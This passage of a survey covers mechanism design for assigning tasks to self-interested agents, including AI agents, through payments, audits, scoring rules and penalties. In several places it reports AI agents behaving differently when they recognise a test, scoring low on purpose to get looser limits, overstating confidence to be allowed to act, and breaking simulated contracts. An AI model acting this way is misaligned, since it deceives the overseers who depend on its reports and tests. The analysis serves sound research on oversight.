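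Agent 1's best report thus depends on whether agent 2 is as reliable as it claims. When tasks are independent, the centre can calculate an agent's payment without knowing how reliable the others truly are. It cannot do this when tasks are done in sequence, because whether an agent gets to work depends on whether the agents before it succeed. Porter and colleagues also show that if tasks depend on one another and their values are not additive, even a centre willing to lose money cannot make honesty a dominant strategy.

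### What an equilibrium can still deliver

The weaker guarantee of truthfulness in ex-post Nash equilibrium is still possible. Porter and colleagues achieve it by computing VCG payments from the executed outcome. The same approach left the honest agent with a loss of 8 in Zhang and de Weerdt's example.

In the example, a delivery is worth 20 to the centre. One route has two legs, the first handled by agent 1 and the second by agent 2, and each leg succeeds with probability 0.5. Agent 1 also owns a direct route that succeeds with probability 0.1. Every attempt costs 1. The two-leg route is worth 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5 on average, where agent 2's expected cost is 0.5 because it attempts its leg only half the time. The direct route is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so the centre chooses the two-leg route. Agent 2's results are as follows.

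| What happens | Probability | Payment to agent 2 | Profit of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both legs succeed | 0.25 | 18 | 17 |
| Agent 1 succeeds, agent 2 fails | 0.25 | −2 | −3 |
| Agent 1 fails | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |

Agent 2 expects to make 2.5, but half the time it pays 2 without touching the package. If agent 1 has lied and its leg always fails, agent 2 pays 2 every time. Agent 2 would then do better to report that it is useless, because the centre would pick the direct route and agent 2 would break even on average. Even when everyone is honest, the centre expects to lose 2.5, because agent 1 expects 3.5 and agent 2 expects 2.5 from a plan worth only 3.5.

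The centre could solve much of this if it could verify what each agent spent. It could then refund those costs and give each agent a small share of the plan's actual net value. With a share of a tenth each, the two agents in the delivery example would expect 0.35 apiece and the centre would keep 2.8. Agent 2 would never lose more than 0.2. Porter and colleagues prove that honesty is still an ex-post equilibrium and that the centre can keep almost the whole value by making the shares small enough. But when the shares are very small, an agent gains very little from being honest, so a modest bribe or an outside interest could outweigh that gain.

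The 2002 conference version of *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013) claimed that every result also holds for agents that fail on purpose. The 2008 version withdraws this claim for dependent tasks, where an agent that fails early may avoid the cost of its later tasks.

### Asking agents about one another

So far, each agent has been the only source for its own success probability. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, object that an agent may not measure its reliability accurately and may have its own idea of what counts as success. In their running example, a film company hires a data centre to render images. The data centre thinks its images are good enough for a feature film but the film company disagrees, so even an honest report from the data centre would mislead the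 company.

The mechanism therefore asks every agent how reliable it thinks each agent is, including itself. A formula called a trust function combines the opinions about an agent into one success probability. A simple version is an average that gives some agents' opinions more weight than others.

But agents that compete for a task now have a reason to disparage each other. Suppose a task is worth 1, two agents can attempt it at no cost, and the centre averages their opinions.

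| | Opinion of agent 1 | Opinion of agent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reliability of agent 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Agent 2 should get the task. Under the most natural extension of Porter and colleagues' payments, the centre would deduct from the winner's reward what the other agent could have offered, ignoring the winner's own opinions. If agent 1 reports that agent 2's reliability is 0, agent 2's average drops to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. The centre then deducts 0.6, which is agent 2's opinion of itself. Agent 1 expects to make 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, whereas an honest report would earn it nothing.

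Ramchurn and colleagues remove this incentive by giving the losers a stake in the result. If the task succeeds, the winner receives its full value and each loser receives that value minus the winner's declared cost. If the task fails, the winner receives nothing and each loser pays the winner's declared cost. The centre also deducts from each agent an amount that doesn't depend on that agent's report. After costs, each agent's expected profit is the expected total value minus that amount, so every agent wants the best agent to get the job.

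The drawback is that agents pay for failures in which they had no part. In one version of the example, no agent's reliability can be below 0.6, so the centre can deduct 0.6 from each agent. Both agents, including the one that did nothing, then receive 0.4 if the task succeeds and pay 0.6 if it fails.

The deduction also determines whether the centre can afford the mechanism. To keep every honest agent willing to take part, Ramchurn and colleagues set the deduction to what the others could have achieved without the agent if it had reported the least favourable opinions possible. If reliabilities can be as low as 0.3, the centre can safely deduct only 0.3. With a winner whose success probability is 0.8, it expects to pay out 1 in total for a task that brings it 0.8 on average. The centre can deduct more, but some less reliable agents will then stay away. Ramchurn and colleagues leave this trade-off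 for later work.

They describe honesty as a dominant strategy, provided each agent takes the others' opinions at face value when it calculates the chance of success. An agent that doubts those opinions gets only the ex-post guarantee. Choosing the best assignment is also NP-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Their program handled 50 agents and 6 tasks within a minute but took hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks.

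### How far payment after execution can go

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, study how general this method is. They let agents have almost any preferences over joint plans. An agent may prefer to work with one partner rather than another, or be made worse off by a plan in which it has no task.

In their example, agent 2 wants a package delivered, which is worth 1 to it. It can try to deliver the package alone, succeeding with probability 0.5, or agent 1 can carry the package part of the way, after which agent 2 is certain to finish. But agent 1 always fails. If payments depend on reports, agent 1 gains by claiming a reliability above 0.5, because the centre then chooses the joint plan and pays agent 1 for a delivery that never happens. If the centre instead sets payments after execution, agent 1 owes 0.5, the value agent 2 could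 have expected from delivering alone.

Zhao and colleagues prove that payment after execution is ex-post truthful for all possible types if and only if every agent's valuation is *multilinear* in the success probabilities. For any agent j with success probability qⱼ, each agent's value for a plan must satisfy

v(qⱼ) = qⱼ·v(1) + (1 − qⱼ)·v(0)

while everyone else's probabilities stay fixed. In words, a partner who succeeds half the time must be worth exactly halfway between one who always succeeds and one who always fails. This is risk neutrality again. The value q₁q₂ of a plan that needs two agents passes the test, but q₁²q₂ does not.

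Many people's preferences fail this test. A traveller with a flight to catch may value a taxi that comes half the time at far less than half the value of one that is certain to come. The centre would use that lower value to compare plans, but the driver's payment would depend on whether the taxi came, and would average half the value of a certain taxi. This mismatch could let some drivers gain by misreporting. The theorem implies that the guarantee no longer covers all cases, but not that someone gains in every case where preferences fail the test.

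Zhao and colleagues also find that the mechanism is individually rational only if a plan never harms an agent that has no task in it. A household harmed by a railway that others build could lose by taking part, even if it reports honestly.

The two papers disagree about which formulas can combine opinions into a measure of trust. Zhao and colleagues state that the formula must be multilinear too, which allows weighted averages and products, but they omit the proof. Ramchurn and colleagues say that their mechanism puts no restriction on the formula. Their argument treats the combined number as the agent's true chance of success. If that is so, the expected payments are correct whatever formula is used. Otherwise, honest opinions may still produce a wrong prediction, which the mechanism cannot correct.

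### Plans revised as private states change

All of these mechanisms collect reports once and then carry out the plan. During a long plan, agents learn things that would change it. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012) gives the example of a taxi dispatcher who assigns cabs to customers based on the locations drivers report. A driver may lie about their location to get more fares.

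In their model, the planner knows each agent's available actions, chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards, but not its current state. In every period, the agents report their states, the planner chooses and enforces the best joint action, and then it makes payments.

The simplest version pays each agent everything that the others earned in that period. Each agent's income then equals the group's total, so it benefits when the planner has accurate information. With n agents, this costs the planner n − 1 times the value of the plan. Cavallo and colleagues therefore also charge each agent what the others could expect to earn under the plan, calculated from the starting state and spread over time, so that payments and charges cancel out on average. Reporting the true state is the best strategy in every period, whatever has happened before, as long as the others are truthful from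 then on and everybody knows that the planner's models are correct.

An agent may join willingly and later want to leave. In one example, a fair coin flip at the start determines whether agent 1 earns 1 or 0 in every later period, while agent 2 earns 0.4 per period. Each period, the planner pays agent 2 whatever agent 1 earns and charges agent 2 the expected amount, 0.5. If agent 1 earns 1, agent 2 nets 0.4 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.9 per period. If agent 1 earns 0, agent 2 loses 0.1 per period and would prefer to leave, although honesty is still its best strategy while it stays.

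The planner cannot safely adjust the charge in response to later events, because an agent's reports can influence which states the others end up in, and the agent could use this to lower its own charge. Cavallo and colleagues suggest resetting the charge whenever the group returns to a state the planner knows, such as the start of each working day. Agents would then have a reason to sign up again at each reset. Between resets, the planner needs some other way to hold them to the plan.

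The model also covers agents that are still learning how good they are. An agent's private state can be its track record, such as one success and two failures, and the beliefs it draws from that record. If only one agent acts at a time, the planner can give each agent a score, called the *Gittins index*, that depends only on that agent's own state. Always choosing the agent with the highest score best balances relying on proven agents and trying out uncertain ones.

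### What the agents must know and the centre must see

Except in this learning version, the proofs assume either that agents know their own chances of success or that their pooled opinions give the right answer. Suppose instead that contractor A sincerely believes its success probability is 0.9 when it is 0.6. Hiring A is worth only 60 − 30 = 30, less than the 40 that B offers, but the centre still hires A. A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 − 30 = −10. The payments penalise A for its overconfidence only after the centre has hired the wrong contractor. Whether language models know their own success probabilities is a question for experiments.

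The centre must also be able to tell whether a task succeeded and, in a joint plan, which agents completed their parts. Suppose A can hand over a worthless imitation at no cost, and the centre mistakes it for real work with probability x. A's expected profit from cheating is 60x − 40(1 − x) = 100x − 40. If x is above 0.6, this is more than the 20 that A expects from honest work. Whenever the imitation passes, the centre pays 60 for nothing instead of keeping the 40 that the mechanism was supposed to guarantee.

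## Theorems and designs for checking claimed capabilities

When payment depends on execution, an agent that made a false claim loses money only after the centre has built a plan on the claim and other agents have paid for their parts. The centre can avoid this wasted planning and spending by checking the claim first. *Verification* means any check of a reported ability or a claimed result against evidence the agent does not control. A free and perfect test of every agent would remove the problem, so most of the theory deals with tests that are costly, noisy or easy to fail on purpose.

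### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In standard models, an agent can claim to be any type. Green and Laffont dropped this assumption in 1986. In their model of *partial verification*, an agent's true type limits which other types it can claim to be, so the designer has fewer lies to deter.

However, restricting the possible lies can break the revelation principle. Suppose a strong agent can pass as middling and a middling agent can pass as weak, but a strong agent cannot pass as weak. If the centre gives a prize to anyone who reports "weak", weak and middling agents get it and strong agents don't. No truthful mechanism can reproduce this result, because it would have to give the prize to anyone who reports "middling", and strong agents can report that too. Bergemann and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as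 C.

An agent in the model can hide an ability but not fake one, so it can pass as another agent only if it can do everything the other can do and its information is at least as good. A test fits this assumption if able agents can fail it on purpose but unable agents cannot pass it. An agent that has memorised leaked answers can pass without the ability, so whether the assumption holds depends on how good the test is.

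Whether such a test helps depends on how capability relates to alignment. In one of the paper's examples, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent observes θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. Its capability c is the highest number it can choose. The owner tests the agent and then caps the number it may choose, as with a spending limit. A higher cap lets the agent respond when θ is high but also gives it more room to overshoot. If the owner knew c and b, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − b and c.

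| Capability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cap if bias falls with capability, from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Best cap if bias rises with capability, from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.7 |

If more capable agents are better aligned, the best cap rises with the test score. No agent gains by underperforming, and the weaker, more biased agents cannot fake a high score, so the owner does as well as if it knew every agent's capability and bias.

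If more capable agents are less aligned, the most capable agent should get a cap of 0.7, but it can deliberately score 0.8 and get a cap of 0.78. To prevent this, the owner must never lower the cap as scores rise. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the owner then does no better with the test than with one cap for everyone. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, that cap is about 0.75. If the most biased agents are in the middle of the range, the owner should give those agents a common cap and relax it only for agents that prove they are very capable.

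In a market for parts of a joint plan, agents more often want to overstate their ability than understate it, because agents that seem more able get more work. A one-sided test would stop them, but a written self-description does not, since an agent can claim anything in writing. *Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as "trust-by-declaration", in which agents advertise their skills in natural language and the software that assigns tasks relies on the advertisements. The paper cites a code analysis which found that 80% of the skills examined departed from their declared behaviour. If the centre has only descriptions, every type can imitate every other, and partial verification does not help.

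### When the work is the test

Sometimes a claimed capability can be tested by observing the work itself. In the task-scheduling problem that Nisan and Ronen introduced in 1999, a centre divides jobs among machines with different owners and wants the last job to finish as early as possible. Only the owner of a machine knows how fast it can work. The owner can claim any speed in advance, but the centre can time the jobs as they run. A machine can work more slowly than its best but not faster, so the timing, like a good test, can understate its ability but not overstate it.

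The centre pays each owner for the time its machine actually took, plus a bonus that falls by 1 for every hour until the last job is finished. Suppose the only job takes 4 hours on machine A and 6 on machine B, and each hour costs the owner 1. If B's owner claims 3 hours, B gets the job. The payment covers its 6 hours of work, but the bonus is 2 lower than if the owner had been honest and A had done the job. The centre calculates each owner's bonus from the measured times of that owner's machine and the times the other owners declared. An honest report leads to the best schedule for those times, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Adding a fixed sum can keep owners from losing money.

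*Matching Tasks to Agents* (2026) uses execution to deal with agents that cannot do the task at all. The centre never fines an agent and pays it only if it completes its task, so an agent with a success probability of 0 earns nothing by claiming the task. If claiming is free, the agent also loses nothing, so it has no positive reason to be honest.

### Auditing a few claims

A centre that tests agents in advance would like to test as few as possible. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few it can test. Their example is a home exam that students mark themselves, after which the teacher can retest some of them in class. Each agent has a competence t between 0 and 1, reports a number r, and receives a grade, which could equally be a rating or a payment. All agents want high grades. The centre wants grades close to competence,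 and it has to respect three constraints:

- Honesty is a dominant strategy.
- An honest agent never gets a grade below its competence, even if others lie.
- No grade is below −x, where x is the maximum penalty.

With x = 0, which is the paper's version of limited liability, a cheat can lose its reward but nothing more.

The mechanism uses a cutoff g and assumes that an audit reveals the agent's true competence:

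1. An agent that reports g or less gets the grade g without an audit.
2. An agent that reports more than g faces an audit with probability (r − g)/(r + x).
3. If there is no audit, the agent gets the grade it reported.
4. If there is an audit, the agent gets r if the report was true and −x if it was false.

An honest agent therefore gets t or g, whichever is higher. Now take an agent that falsely reports some r above g. With q for the probability of an audit, its expected grade is

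(1 − q)·r + q·(−x) = r − q(r + x) = r − (r − g) = g.

A bigger lie brings a higher grade if it goes unnoticed but is more likely to trigger an audit. These two effects cancel exactly, so every lie above the cutoff has an expected value of g. An honest agent gets at least g, so no agent gains by lying.

With g = 0.5, a report of 0.9 leads to an audit with probability 0.4/0.9, or 44%, if x = 0, and 0.4/1.9, or 21%, if x = 1. The next table shows the results for agents whose competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bias is the average grade minus the average competence.

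| Cutoff g | Share audited, x = 0 | Share audited, x = 1 | Average upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 16% | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 3% | 2% | 0.281 |

A higher cutoff requires fewer audits but gives weak agents better grades than they deserve. At g = 0.5, an agent with no competence gets a grade of 0.5. A registry of AI agents would need a cutoff low enough that overrating the weakest agents does no harm.

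Meir and colleagues prove that no mechanism satisfying the three constraints can beat the cutoff rule on both audits and bias. In any such mechanism, let g be the most that a liar can expect. Honest agents must get at least g, or some of them would lie, so the bias is at least as large as under the cutoff rule. An agent that reports r and isn't audited must get at least r, because it may be honest. If reports of r are audited with probability q, a liar that reports r therefore expects at least (1 − q)r − qx. Since a liar can expect at most g, q must be at least (r − g)/(r + x), which is the cutoff rule's audit probability.

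The proof holds for any distribution of competence, though the savings depend on the distribution. For the scores of American students on the SAT, a university admissions test, the centre can keep the average bias under 5% of the grade by auditing 20% of the students, even with x = 0. If the centre doesn't know the distribution, it can set each agent's cutoff from the reports of all the others, so that no agent influences its own cutoff. With n agents, this raises the average bias by at most 1/n and requires no extra audits.

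Two features limit what the mechanism can do for a joint plan. An agent whose competence is below the cutoff expects g whether or not it lies, so it has no incentive to be honest, though a slightly higher audit rate would give it one. The rule also makes no allowance for sincere mistakes. An agent with a competence of 0.8 that believes it is at 0.9 has an expected grade of 0.5, the same as a deliberate liar. This matters for language models because a chatbot can promise the impossible without intending to deceive.

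The third limitation is competition. Meir and colleagues note that their mechanism can allocate something only if each agent's chance of receiving it depends solely on that agent's own report. The mechanism therefore suits a registry that rates agents or admits them to a pool, but not a centre that chooses the best of several candidates for one part of a plan.

### Tests with noisy results

If test results are noisy, an honest agent may score below its report by bad luck. The cutoff rule would then penalise it as a liar. To avoid this, Meir and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing penalty with a *proper scoring rule*. This is a formula that rewards a prediction according to what then happens, and whose expected reward is highest when the prediction is what the forecaster truly expects. (The rule is *strictly* proper if every other prediction does worse.)

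One such rule pays 2sr − r² for a report r and a test score s. If the agent's scores average t, it expects

2tr − r² = t² − (r − t)²,

which is highest at r = t. An agent with t = 0.6 expects 0.36 from an honest report and 0.27 from a report of 0.9. The centre doesn't have to decide whether any single score proves a lie.

The rule requires a test score, however, and simply applying it to a random sample of agents does not keep them honest. Meir and colleagues therefore choose the audit probability and the grades so that each agent's expected grade follows the scoring rule even though most individual outcomes do not. In their simplest version, the centre audits an agent with probability r. Without an audit, the agent gets r + ¼. With an audit, it gets 2s − ¾. Its expected grade is

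(1 − r)(r + ¼) + r(2t − ¾) = ¼ + 2tr − r²,

which is the scoring rule plus a constant. The constant ensures that an honest agent expects at least its competence, although an unlucky test can leave it with less.

This requires many more audits. If competence is spread evenly, the centre audits half of the agents, with an average bias of 1/12 and a lowest possible grade of −¾. With perfect tests, the same bias and the same maximum penalty, the cutoff rule would audit only about 11% of agents. More elaborate versions reduce the bias but need larger penalties or more audits. Meir and colleagues conjecture that, with x = 0, no mechanism does better than randomly choosing between auditing everyone and giving everyone the top grade without a test.

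Under these rules, agents also cannot gain by failing the test on purpose, because a higher score never lowers the grade. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, agents underperform because a low score can bring them a looser cap. A centre that uses one test both to assign work and to decide on restrictions gives agents a reason to score high and a reason to score low.

### Peers as a check

Where no test exists, the centre may be able to compare agents' reports with each other. Ramchurn and colleagues' mechanism collects opinions about reliability, but its payments depend on whether tasks succeed. *Peer scoring* does not depend on task outcomes. The centre treats each agent's report as a prediction of the others' reports and pays the agent using a proper scoring rule.

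Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of type H or L. Half the time, both are H. Otherwise one of them, chosen at random, is L. An agent of type H believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, while an agent of type L is certain that the other is H. Each agent reports only its own type, and the centre works out the corresponding belief. The agent's score is twice the probability assigned by this belief to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of the belief's probabilities.

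| | Other agent reports H | Other agent reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, type H expects a score of 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying, and type L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. The centre can multiply these scores until they outweigh anything an agent could gain by misreporting. It also adds a reward that cancels the agent's own preferences among the actions in the plan, and prohibits all other actions. Bergemann and colleagues prove that these steps make honesty and obedience an equilibrium for any plan the agents can carry out.

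The assumptions are very strong. The centre must know what each type of agent believes about the other agents, and it must be able to give unlimited rewards at no cost to itself. Any two types of the same agent must also hold different beliefs about the other agents. If a competent and an incompetent agent hold the same beliefs about the others, their reports earn the same expected score, and the centre cannot tell them apart.

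Peer scoring is also vulnerable to collusion. When one agent is H and the other L, honest reports earn 1/9 and 1, a total of 10/9. If both report H, they earn 7/9 each, a total of 14/9, so two agents with a common owner would prefer to both report H. Some evidence suggests that the method can work with language models. Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment by Qiu and colleagues (2026) in which training on peer-scored answers restored most of the accuracy that a model had lost through training to deceive.

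### When a confident report wins the work

Proper scoring rules assume that the agent cares only about its score. But the centre usually wants confidence reports in order to decide who gets the work, and an agent that wants the work then has a reason to exaggerate. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent that reports a probability of success r before it acts. Its true probability is p. A supervisor approves the action with probability A(r), and acting is worth R to the agent. Leaving out a constant, its expected payoff is

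−w·(r − p)² + v·A(r)·R,

where w and v are the weights on accuracy and on being allowed to act. The first term comes from the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule that penalises the squared error of a forecast.

Suppose that p = 0.6, R = 1, w = 1, and the supervisor approves any report of at least 0.8. An honest agent loses nothing on accuracy but doesn't get to act. If it reports 0.8 instead, it loses 0.04 on accuracy and gains v, so it exaggerates whenever v is above 0.04. A gradual approval rule does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. If A(r) = r, the best report is p + v/(2w), as long as this is below 1, which is higher than p for any positive v.

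Lovén and colleagues conclude that if some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable competence, it cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without asking permission. Exaggeration is also hard to detect, because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting an exaggeration half as large takes about four times as many observations.

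The contractors in Porter and colleagues' mechanism also win work by reporting a high chance of success, but honesty is their dominant strategy because the winner's only reward is a payment tied to the result. In Lovén and colleagues' model, an agent benefits from being allowed to act whether or not it succeeds. A contractor can also benefit from winning a job regardless of the result. Contractor B expected to lose 20 by falsely claiming a success probability of 0.9, but if winning the job also brought it customer data worth 25, lying would be profitable.

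Researchers found this conflict in forecasting well before they studied it in AI agents. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Chen and colleagues that a decision maker can restore honesty by choosing every option with some positive probability and dividing each score by the probability of the option chosen. Scores for unlikely choices then count for more, so the forecaster's expected score no longer depends on which option its report favours. However, the centre cannot rescale a benefit that the agent gets from the work itself. In a joint plan, randomising would also sometimes give an essential part to an agent that the centre expects to fail.

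An agent's report can also influence the later judgement of its work. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) considers a marketplace where AI agents bid to migrate a company's production system. Each submits a description of its skills, a plan and a forecast. If one language model reads the bids, picks the winner, judges the finished work and sets the payment, a persuasive bid can affect both the choice of winner and the judgement of the work. Della Penna's design uses the bids to help choose the winner but bases payment on evidence from outside the winner's bid, such as hidden tests, execution records or a later audit.

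He proves that honest advice remains the best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than the best lie when the evaluation is fully independent, and D is the most the agent could gain from the decision itself. L is the range of possible payments, and ε is the most that the report can change the probability of any verdict. If payments range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.1 and D is 0, the condition holds only if ε is below 0.05. Scaling up all payments increases γ and L by the same factor, so it can outweigh D but cannot make up for a biased evaluator. Independent audits can make up for this bias. If ε is 0.08 in the same example, the centre needs to use them to settle more than 37.5% of cases, chosen at random.

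### Tests for advertised skills

Gao and colleagues have built a registry that tests skills before agents can use them widely. A skill is an AI model or a set of scripts that an agent can call. A provider submits the skill with a description, and specialised language-model agents check whether the two match. The registry records the result and a digital fingerprint of the skill on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can secretly alter.

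In a test with 50 AI models, the system accepted all 40 honest ones and caught all 10 adversarial ones. Ten is a small sample, and a system that missed a quarter of such cases would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A harder test used 171 skills from ClawHub, a public collection of scripts for AI agents. The system judged 1,478 of their features with 83.91% accuracy, getting roughly 240 wrong. The ledger can protect these verdicts from tampering but cannot correct the errors. At this level of accuracy, a rule that severely penalises every detected mismatch would also penalise many honest providers, so the problem is closer to Meir and colleagues' noisy tests than to their cutoff mechanism.

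Theorists have begun to work on written skill descriptions. Della Penna lists a 2026 poster by von Allmen, "Robustly Incentive Compatible Task Allocation for Agents with Textually Self-Described Skills", among those accepted for a workshop on mechanism design with large language models. EC'26's *Workshops* (2026) dates the workshop to 6 July. Della Penna reports that the manuscript was not public when he wrote his paper that month. The title describes the missing result, a way to assign tasks based on self-descriptions without rewarding exaggeration, but not what von Allmen assumes or proves.

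### What a passed test leaves open

A good test puts a lower bound on what an agent can do but does not determine what it will do once it has the job. An agent may pass the test with an expensive model and then do the work with a cheaper one. The fingerprint in a registry helps prevent this only if the centre can see which version ran. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can tell test transcripts from real use at rates well above chance, so an agent may behave well only when it recognises a test.

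Even an agent that changes nothing after the test may refuse to act. Agent 2 in Zhang and de Weerdt's example would have passed any test of its ability, but it would still have gained by defaulting if it were paid in advance.

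## Theorems on penalties for undelivered commitments

Agent 2 defaults because it already has its money and saves the cost of the work. A non-delivery penalty can take that gain away. Suppose an agent gains g by not acting, the centre notices missing work with probability d, and the penalty is F. An agent that does nothing expects to pay dF, so refusing brings no gain if

dF ≥ g.

Agent 2 saves 1 by not working. A penalty of 1 is just enough to offset that gain if the centre detects every default, but if it detects only one in ten, the penalty has to be 10. Language-model agents do take such gains when nothing stops them. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* that these agents broke simulated supply contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes.

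### What penalties cost honest agents

The condition assumes that an agent that tries will succeed. If it succeeds only with probability q, trying costs it c and still leaves it with an expected penalty of (1 − q)dF. It will therefore try only if

qdF ≥ c,

which means that it takes a larger penalty to keep a less reliable agent working.

An agent that cannot do the work saves no cost by not trying. But if the centre pays w in advance, the agent can join, collect w and do nothing, so only a penalty with dF ≥ w deters it from joining. The table gives both penalties for a job that pays 2 in advance, costs 1 to attempt, and succeeds four times in five when an able agent tries.

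| Chance that the centre notices | Penalty that keeps an able agent working | Penalty that keeps out an agent unable to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 20 |

Honest agents pay these penalties too, because they sometimes fail. Under the penalties in the last column, an honest agent expects to pay 0.4 whatever the detection rate, which leaves it 0.6 of its profit of 1. But its risk rises as detection becomes less likely. With certain detection the agent pays 2 one time in five, and with 10% detection it pays 20 one time in fifty. An agent that fails more than half the time would expect to pay more than 1, so it will turn the job down even if it would have tried in good faith.

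Limited liability caps the penalty F. If an agent can lose at most 3, the penalty keeps an able agent working only if the centre detects at least 42% of failures, and it keeps out incapable agents only if the centre detects at least 67%. Raising the nominal penalty cannot make up for lower detection rates.

The centre can instead hold back the payment until the work is due. If the agent has no money of its own and the centre notices half of all failures, the centre has to offer 2.5 instead of 2 to make trying worthwhile. An agent that tries expects to make 2.5 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.25, and an agent that does nothing also expects 1.25, because half the time nobody notices. The centre therefore overpays honest agents and still attracts incapable ones, and only better detection can fix both problems.

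None of this depends on who receives the penalty. The centre can keep it or, as Zhang and de Weerdt propose, use it to compensate the agents that the default harmed.

### Bidding in penalties

To set a penalty, the centre needs private information about how reliable an agent is and what it would gain by defaulting. Ma, Meir and colleagues (2018), in *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, let the agents bid for the penalty themselves. They start from a familiar problem at universities, where every room is booked but many are empty. Assigning a room is similar to assigning a part in a joint plan, because the centre commits it to one agent in advance and others lose if that agent doesn't turn up.

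In their model, using the resource is worth W to the group, on top of whatever it is worth to the agent. An agent does not know its own value V when it bids. V can be negative if something better comes up, or minus infinity if the agent cannot come at all. The mechanism has a maximum penalty Z and works as follows:

1. Each agent names the highest no-show penalty it would accept, up to Z. If it would accept Z, it may also offer an upfront payment.
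2. The centre adds up the two parts of each bid and gives the resource to the highest bidder.
3. The winner gets the terms that the second-highest bidder offered. It pays the upfront part now and owes the penalty part if it does not use the resource.
4. The winner learns its actual value v and decides. With a penalty of z, it uses the resource if v ≥ −z.

Step 4 is the deterrence condition with certain detection. Before it knows its value, an agent that faces a penalty of z and no upfront payment expects

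u(z) = E[max(V, −z)].

An agent should bid the harshest terms on which it would break even. If u(Z) is positive, those terms are the penalty Z and an upfront payment of u(Z). Otherwise, they are the penalty z at which u(z) is zero. As in a second-price auction, this is a dominant strategy because an agent's own bid determines only whether it wins.

Take two agents. Agent 1 can use the resource with probability 0.8 and then values it at 10. Agent 2 can use it with probability 0.3 and then values it at 30. For an agent that can come with probability p and then gains w,

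u(z) = pw − (1 − p)z,

which gives 8 − 0.2z for agent 1 and 9 − 0.7z for agent 2. With Z = 0 there are no penalties, and the mechanism is an ordinary second-price auction.

| Maximum penalty Z | Agent 1 bids | Agent 2 bids | Winner and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 upfront | 9 upfront | Agent 2: 8 upfront |
| 5 | Penalty 5, plus 7 upfront | Penalty 5, plus 5.5 upfront | Agent 1: 5.5 upfront, and 5 for a no-show |
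| 20 | Penalty 20, plus 4 upfront | Penalty 12.9 | Agent 1: 12.9 for a no-show |
| No limit | Penalty 40 | Penalty 12.9 | Agent 1: 12.9 for a no-show |

The second-price auction picks agent 2, and the resource goes unused 70% of the time. Any maximum above 2 picks agent 1, which uses it 80% of the time. Without a maximum, agent 1 pays only if it fails to appear, and its expected profit is 8 − 0.2 × 12.9, or about 5.4.

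Penalty bids reflect reliability because each agent weighs the penalty by its chance of having to pay it. Raising the penalty by 1 costs agent 1 an average of 0.2 and agent 2 an average of 0.7. The highest penalty an agent will accept is w·p/(1 − p), its value multiplied by its odds of turning up, which are 4 to 1 for agent 1 and 3 to 7 for agent 2. A less reliable agent can still win if its value is high enough. If agent 2 valued the resource at 100, it would accept a penalty of 42.9 and win, although it would appear only 30% of the time.

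The right maximum depends on W. Including the benefit to the group, assigning the resource to agent 1 is worth 8 + 0.8W and assigning it to agent 2 is worth 9 + 0.3W, so agent 1 is the better choice only if W is above 2. If Z equals W, the mechanism switches from agent 2 to agent 1 at exactly that point. Ma and colleagues prove that with this setting the mechanism never does worse than a second-price auction, either in how often the winner uses the resource or in total value. They also prove that it does best in every case among a broad class of mechanisms that always assign the resource and leave neither the agents nor the centre with an expected loss. If the centre could accept losses, an ordinary auction that also pays the winner W for using the resource would be simpler and ideal.

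Penalties can also change whether the winner shows up. In another of the paper's examples, W is 50, and an agent values the resource at 40 with probability 0.4, values it at −10 with probability 0.4, and cannot come with probability 0.2. Without a penalty, the agent shows up only when its value is 40. With a penalty of 30, it also shows up when its value is −10, so the probability that the resource is used doubles from 40% to 80%, and expected total value rises from 36 to 52.

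These results assume that the winner will pay any penalty it owes. Suppose agent 2 can lose no more than 5. It expects at least 9 − 0.7 × 5 = 5.5 however large the penalty it accepts, so it can outbid agent 1 by accepting a penalty it could not pay. A centre that wants penalty bids to reveal reliability has to cap the penalty at an amount every bidder can pay. The results extend to several identical resources. With several different resources, honesty is still a dominant strategy, but the optimality proofs no longer apply. The VCG mechanism sometimes gives a better result in that case, although Ma and colleagues' mechanism did better on average in their simulations.

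### Penalty contracts for a shared target

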